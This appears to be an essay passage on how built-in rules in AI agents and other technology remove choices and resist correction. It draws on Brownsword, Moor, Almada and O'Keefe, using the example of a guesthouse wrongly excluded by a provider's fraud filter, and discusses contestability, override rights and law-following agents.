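The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for controls that remove an option instead of forbidding it. He worries that people lose the chance to do the right thing by choice. They also lose the chance to disobey and defend their decision. For example, if a car cannot exceed the speed limit, a driver rushing to a hospital arrives late instead of speeding and explaining the emergency to a judge.

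Outsiders can also find it hard to contest built-in rules. If a provider's fraud filter wrongly classes a small guesthouse as unsafe, booking agents stop showing it to their users. The owner notices only that reservations have fallen, and there is no official decision to appeal against.

In his essay, Moor imagined a future in which computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing the ability to override. That argument is strong when the person overriding the system endangers others, but much weaker when a user wants to override it to spend 601 euros of their own money.

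Almada does not reject regulation by design, but suggests ways to make it easier to correct. Designers can involve the people a system will affect. They can build the system in modules, so that someone can change one rule without rewriting the rest, and keep logs that show where a bad result came from. Regulators can require such practices and recall systems that nobody can repair.

Ageing code is less of a problem for consumer agents, because providers run many of them on their own computers and update them often. This lets a provider correct a rule overnight, but it also lets the provider tighten or drop one just as quickly without telling anyone.

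O'Keefe and colleagues offer a different reply, arguing that if agents have to follow some set of rules, laws passed by a democratic legislature have a better claim to be followed than values chosen by a company. An agent that consulted the current statute would also keep up with amendments. But it would still apply the law as its provider had trained it to, so the guesthouse's owner would face the same difficulty if the model misapplied a consumer protection rule. The owner needs to be told of the exclusion and the reason for it, and to have it reviewed by someone other than the provider. Providers could offer this voluntarily, but the owner is not their customer and could not insist on it without a law.
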